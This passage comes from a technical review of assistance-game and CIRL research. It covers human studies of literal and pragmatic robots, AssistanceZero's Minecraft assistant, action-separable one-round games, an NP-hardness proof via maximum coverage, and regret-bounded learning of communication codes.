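A robot designer can't choose how people behave, and the simulations don't show whether real users teach the robot. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and the other with IRL. Each participant played four games with each robot, one each for two, three, four and five possible recipes. The robot moved first, and the pair had two rounds to finish the dish.

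Across all games, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots performed about equally with two, three and four recipes, but the CIRL robot did significantly better with five. Each participant played only one five-recipe game with each robot, so that result comes from 12 games per robot.

Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot, nine found it easier to work with, and as a group they rated it higher for fluency, trust and capability. But the researchers had told them that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not, and these labels may have affected their behaviour and ratings. Ten participants also had a technical background.

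Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One reported choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, regardless of the partner. If people generally do this, a pragmatic robot's assumption is reasonable, at least in a task short enough for a person to see which action is informative.

### Robots that wrongly expect to be taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when a robot doesn't know whether the human is teaching. A literal human simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human also tries to teach the robot. A literal robot expects the first kind of human, and a pragmatic robot expects the second. In one example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement,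 but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts out thinking both answers equally likely then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one-third, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. If the person was not teaching, the pragmatic robot is wrong to rule out that grass is allowed.

They proved a ranking that holds in any game with a shared payoff. Writing U for the payoff, H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot, it is

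```
U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)
```

The left and right inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it is designed for. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. A pragmatic robot paired with a literal human therefore never does better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human, and can do worse.

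Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid in which three colours of tile could each be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were asked only to earn points, while in the other they knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive a bonus for the learner's points.

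As the ranking predicts, a pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not trying to teach than a literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did much better than the literal one in simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was how real people differed from that model.

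Some people in the teaching group were probably not teaching in the way the pedagogic model assumes, since it fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, one model better predicts an action that already identifies the goal, so the improvement doesn't help the robot infer it. The other better separates the goals when the action is ambiguous, and so gives the true goals a higher overall probability (0.148 against 0.125, after correcting an exponent in the published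 calculation).

A robot could instead try to learn how each partner communicates, but noticing differences between partners may not be enough. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three language models build block structures for two speakers. One speaker left out details only when the context supplied them, while the other sometimes left out details when the context suggested the wrong ones. The models reported less confidence after vague instructions from the unreliable speaker. But when they could ask a question for a small penalty, they didn't use this difference efficiently. They either asked too often regardless of the speaker or guessed when they were unsure.

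Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that pragmatic robots give people more control because they respond more strongly to human cues, whether or not their model of the human is accurate. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. The goal is one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. If the human places a block at the side, a literal robot doubles its odds on the first shape. Starting from a probability of 0.2, it reaches only one-third, so it builds the second shape. No move by the human would make it build the first, however rational it takes the human to be. A pragmatic robot treats a block at the side as a request for the first shape and builds it.

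The same responsiveness causes errors when people are not signalling. A literal human who wants the second shape places the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. With the same starting probability of 0.2, the pragmatic robot would fail 40% of the time with literal humans, compared with 20% for the literal robot. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half the people it works with are signalling.

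## Larger games, special cases and a hardness proof, 2020–2026

The 2018 update can choose the human's action separately for each goal because the human knows the goal and everything the robot knows. Later work showed that this kind of separation doesn't require a player who sees the whole state and that it extends to teams of more than two.

### When one player knows all that another knows

In *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (2020), Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet studied pairs of agents in which neither can see the full state, but one sees everything that the other sees and does. In a kitchen, the better-informed agent could be a human who knows the recipe and can read all the robot's sensors, but doesn't know whether the oven is hot. They proved that an optimal plan can replace each agent's full history with a summary. The better-informed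 agent's summary is a belief about the state, and the other agent's is a probability distribution over what that belief might be. The planner can then work out the two agents' decisions independently instead of searching over every combination.

In a CIRL game the human knows the state, so the robot's distribution over the human's beliefs reduces to an ordinary belief about the goal. Xie and colleagues note that in this case their method is equivalent to the 2016 and 2018 methods.

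*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to chains of command, in which each player knows everything its subordinate knows. One example is a line of self-driving vehicles, each sending all its data to the vehicle behind. To plan one step, the algorithm holds the policy for all later steps fixed. Starting with the top player, it finds the best action for each history and each set of actions the subordinates might take. It then averages over what the top player might know and continues down the chain in the same way. With a human at the top and a robot at the bottom, this is much the same calculation as in 2018.

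One such step takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of players, situations and actions, whereas listing every combination of decision rules would take double-exponential time. But the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of players and time steps, so the total computation time does too. Holding the later policy fixed also avoids the double counting in the PBVI formula of 2018, because every value then belongs to a policy that the team could follow.

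*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives more general conditions under which a planner can make each joint choice in polynomial time, by choosing for each agent separately or for one agent after another.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a game far too large for exact planning, set in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human and the assistant can both place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the human can see the blueprint of the house they are building. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change. There are over 20,000 possible actions and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

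Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing a model of the human in advance. Rohin Shah and colleagues had shown in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that finding the best response to a fixed human policy means solving an ordinary POMDP, which Laidlaw's team calls an assistance POMDP.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), did badly on this POMDP. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where blocks belong were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs: a policy for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the goal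 and a prediction of the human's next action. One simulation in the search runs as follows:

1. The program picks the assistant action much as POMCP does, but the exploration bonus is also larger for actions that the policy output favours.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. At a history that is not yet in the tree, it uses the network's estimate of future reward instead of playing random actions to the end.

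For each of the 1,100 positions, the network gives a probability for each of ten block types, which makes 11,000 numbers. The program uses these to estimate the reward for a change at any position without listing the 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, because that reward depends only on what the blueprint shows there.

The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that they had kept out of training:

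| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The choice of human model strongly affected how well the assistants performed. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, including one that approximates a Boltzmann-rational human. That model predicted real people's actions poorly and finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. Assistants trained with it, or with another simulated human that maximized reward, performed worst. This is evidence against using the Boltzmann model from earlier CIRL work in a task this large. The best assistants were trained with models that combine tree search with imitation of people, learned from 18 recordings of five players.

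In a study, 16 people each built the same house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that imitated recorded human helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others.

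Because the human's policy is fixed, the planner no longer searches for the best way for the two players to communicate. In the formal model, the human's action depends only on the world state and the goal, not on what the assistant currently believes. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. However, the 2016 result also lets the human's action depend on the robot's belief, which can make a difference. Suppose there are four goals, and at each step the human presses one of two buttons, which changes nothing in the world. A human who keeps track of what the robot has learned can identify the goal in two presses, because the first narrows four goals to two and the second picks between them. This can't be done with certainty for all four goals if the human has to follow the same rule for both presses.

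The loss may be smaller in practice. The imitation models remember earlier moves, and half of the recordings show people working with a human helper, so the models may reproduce some of the teaching people do. But the assistant can only adapt to the human model's habits and can't find a better code for both players. It also isn't guaranteed to be optimal, because Laidlaw and colleagues don't prove a limit on the network's errors, and even a perfect solution would be the best response only to the simulated human.

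### Games that one signal can settle

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the strategic human and restrict the game instead. They argue that even with the exponential saving from the 2018 Bellman update, planning over beliefs is too slow for a robot to do while working with someone. In their assistance game, the human moves first at each step, and the robot sees that move before choosing its own.

In their block-building game, call the shape with both new blocks at the side shape A, and the one with a block on top shape B. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1:

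| Human's block, then robot's | Reward for shape A | Reward for shape B |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

The method builds up the robot's strategy through a series of imagined players:

1. A human who ignores the robot places a block at the side for shape A, and is equally likely to choose either position for shape B.
2. A literal robot expects that human, so it treats a block on top as proof of shape B. It chooses its reply with some noise.
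3. A pedagogic human chooses the block that works best with the literal robot.
4. A pragmatic robot expects the pedagogic human. This is the robot that people actually work with.

The literal robot has to be noisy because, without noise, a literal robot that starts with a probability of 0.2 for shape A always completes shape B, and the human has no reason to prefer either block. With β = 1, the robot answers a side block with another side block 34% of the time and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. A human who wants shape A then expects a reward of 0.68 from a side block and −0.24 from a top block. A human who wants shape B expects 1.32 from a side block and 1.76 from a top block. The two goals therefore lead to different moves, so the pragmatic robot can infer the goal from the human's move.

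This advantage can be very small. With β = 5 for the literal robot, the side block's advantage for shape A falls from 0.92 to 0.07. The optimality proof assumes a perfectly rational human, who acts on any advantage, but a human who makes mistakes may not act on one this small.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if, at the current state and belief, the human can reveal the goal without losing any reward. More precisely, no action can be best for the pedagogic human under more than one goal, and after any best action the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game qualifies because the pair can earn the maximum of 2 for either shape. The paperclip game of 2016 does not, because the human sometimes gives up 0.02 to make the goal clear.

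For action-separable games, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies, even if the game continues for many more steps. No pair can do better than one in which both players know the goal. In these games, the robot learns the goal from a single signal that sacrifices no reward, so the pair does equally well for every goal and no longer needs to plan over beliefs.

If the robot already has the values a fully informed pair could achieve, the algorithm checks whether the game qualifies and finds the signals in time proportional to |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|. Computing those values requires a separate plan for each goal, but the plans involve no uncertainty about what the human wants.

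The conditions are demanding because each goal needs at least one human action to itself. There can't be more goals than human actions, which rules out the Minecraft game. If one action is best for several goals, the algorithm rejects the game, and the researchers leave such partial signals to future work. They tested the method only on the block game. The method also assumes that the human will teach, which Milli and Dragan questioned.

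### Why the general problem stays hard

When there are more goals than signals, the players must decide which goals share a signal. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, proved that this decision can be intractable even in a single-round game, in which the human acts and the robot replies.

Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem: given a collection of sets and a number k, choose k of the sets that together contain as many elements as possible. They turn any such problem into an assistance game:

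- Each element is a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely.
- The human has k actions, which serve only as messages.
- Each robot action is one of the sets.
- The pair earns 1 if the robot's set contains the goal, and 0 otherwise.

The robot's policy assigns a set to each message. If any of these sets contains the goal, the human can send the corresponding message and the pair earns 1. The expected reward is therefore the proportion of goals that the chosen sets cover, and finding the best policies solves the coverage problem.

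Suppose there are six goals, two messages and the sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. A greedy planner takes the largest set first. Either remaining set then adds only one new goal, so the planner covers five. The best pair is {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, which covers all six, with one message meaning "odd" and the other "even".

Greedy choice can't do much worse than this, because each new set closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best coverage. It reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is 75% for two messages and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of messages grows. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, and the construction carries his result over to assistance games. Random policies don't help, because a computer can quickly turn any such policy into a fixed response table that does at least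 as well.

The result also covers CIRL games, in which the players move at the same time. A two-step game is enough if only the human's action matters in the first step and only the robot's in the second.

The hardness proof is consistent with the 2018 result. In the six-goal example, the coordinator method would compare 2⁶ = 64 human decision rules with each of 3² = 9 response tables, or 576 pairs. The 2018 approach finds only the best message for each goal under each table, which takes 9 × 6 × 2 = 108 lookups. The work no longer grows exponentially with the number of goals, but the number of response tables, |A^R|^|A^H|, still grows exponentially with the number of messages. With 20 messages and 20 sets, there are about 10²⁶ tables. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same shortcut, pairing each robot policy with the human's best response. Their proof implies that no polynomial-time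 method can replace the remaining search in every game, unless P = NP.

The one-round game is hard because both players' policies must be chosen together. It would be easy if either were fixed. The robot could pick the best set for each message separately if it knew the human's code, and a human who knew the robot's table could find a message that works in one pass through it. AssistanceZero avoids the difficulty by fixing the human model, and the one-round method does so by requiring a free signal for every goal.

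### Learning a code over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give learning algorithms that approach the 1 − 1/e limit when two players repeat a one-step game many times. The human's preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. The robot sees the reward after each round, unlike in a CIRL game.

The researchers measure performance by regret, which is (1 − 1/e) times the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus what the players earned. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

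The human runs a planner that uses past preferences to choose policies for both players, and then follows the human's part. The planner relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new response adds less value when the robot's table already serves more goals. The robot doesn't know the plan, so for each human action it runs a separate procedure that learns from the rewards which response works best. The planner changes its policies only about √T times, which gives the robot time to adapt.

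If the players agree on a code beforehand, the human can announce each new response table through a sequence of actions. Regret then grows only as √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds, compared with about 16 times as many without the code. No efficient learner can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e with regret that grows no faster than T raised to a fixed power below 1, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

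These guarantees require the human to follow the algorithm, and real people are unlikely to optimize over all past rounds before each move. The guarantees also fail if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved. With five preferences and four messages, the adversary can limit the learners to a 50% success rate because they can't coordinate their random choices. In hindsight, some fixed code would have succeeded at least 80% of the time, so the learners fall slightly below even 1 − 1/e of its success rate.

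The researchers leave open how to extend their algorithms to long interactions in which the preference stays the same, as in the original CIRL game.
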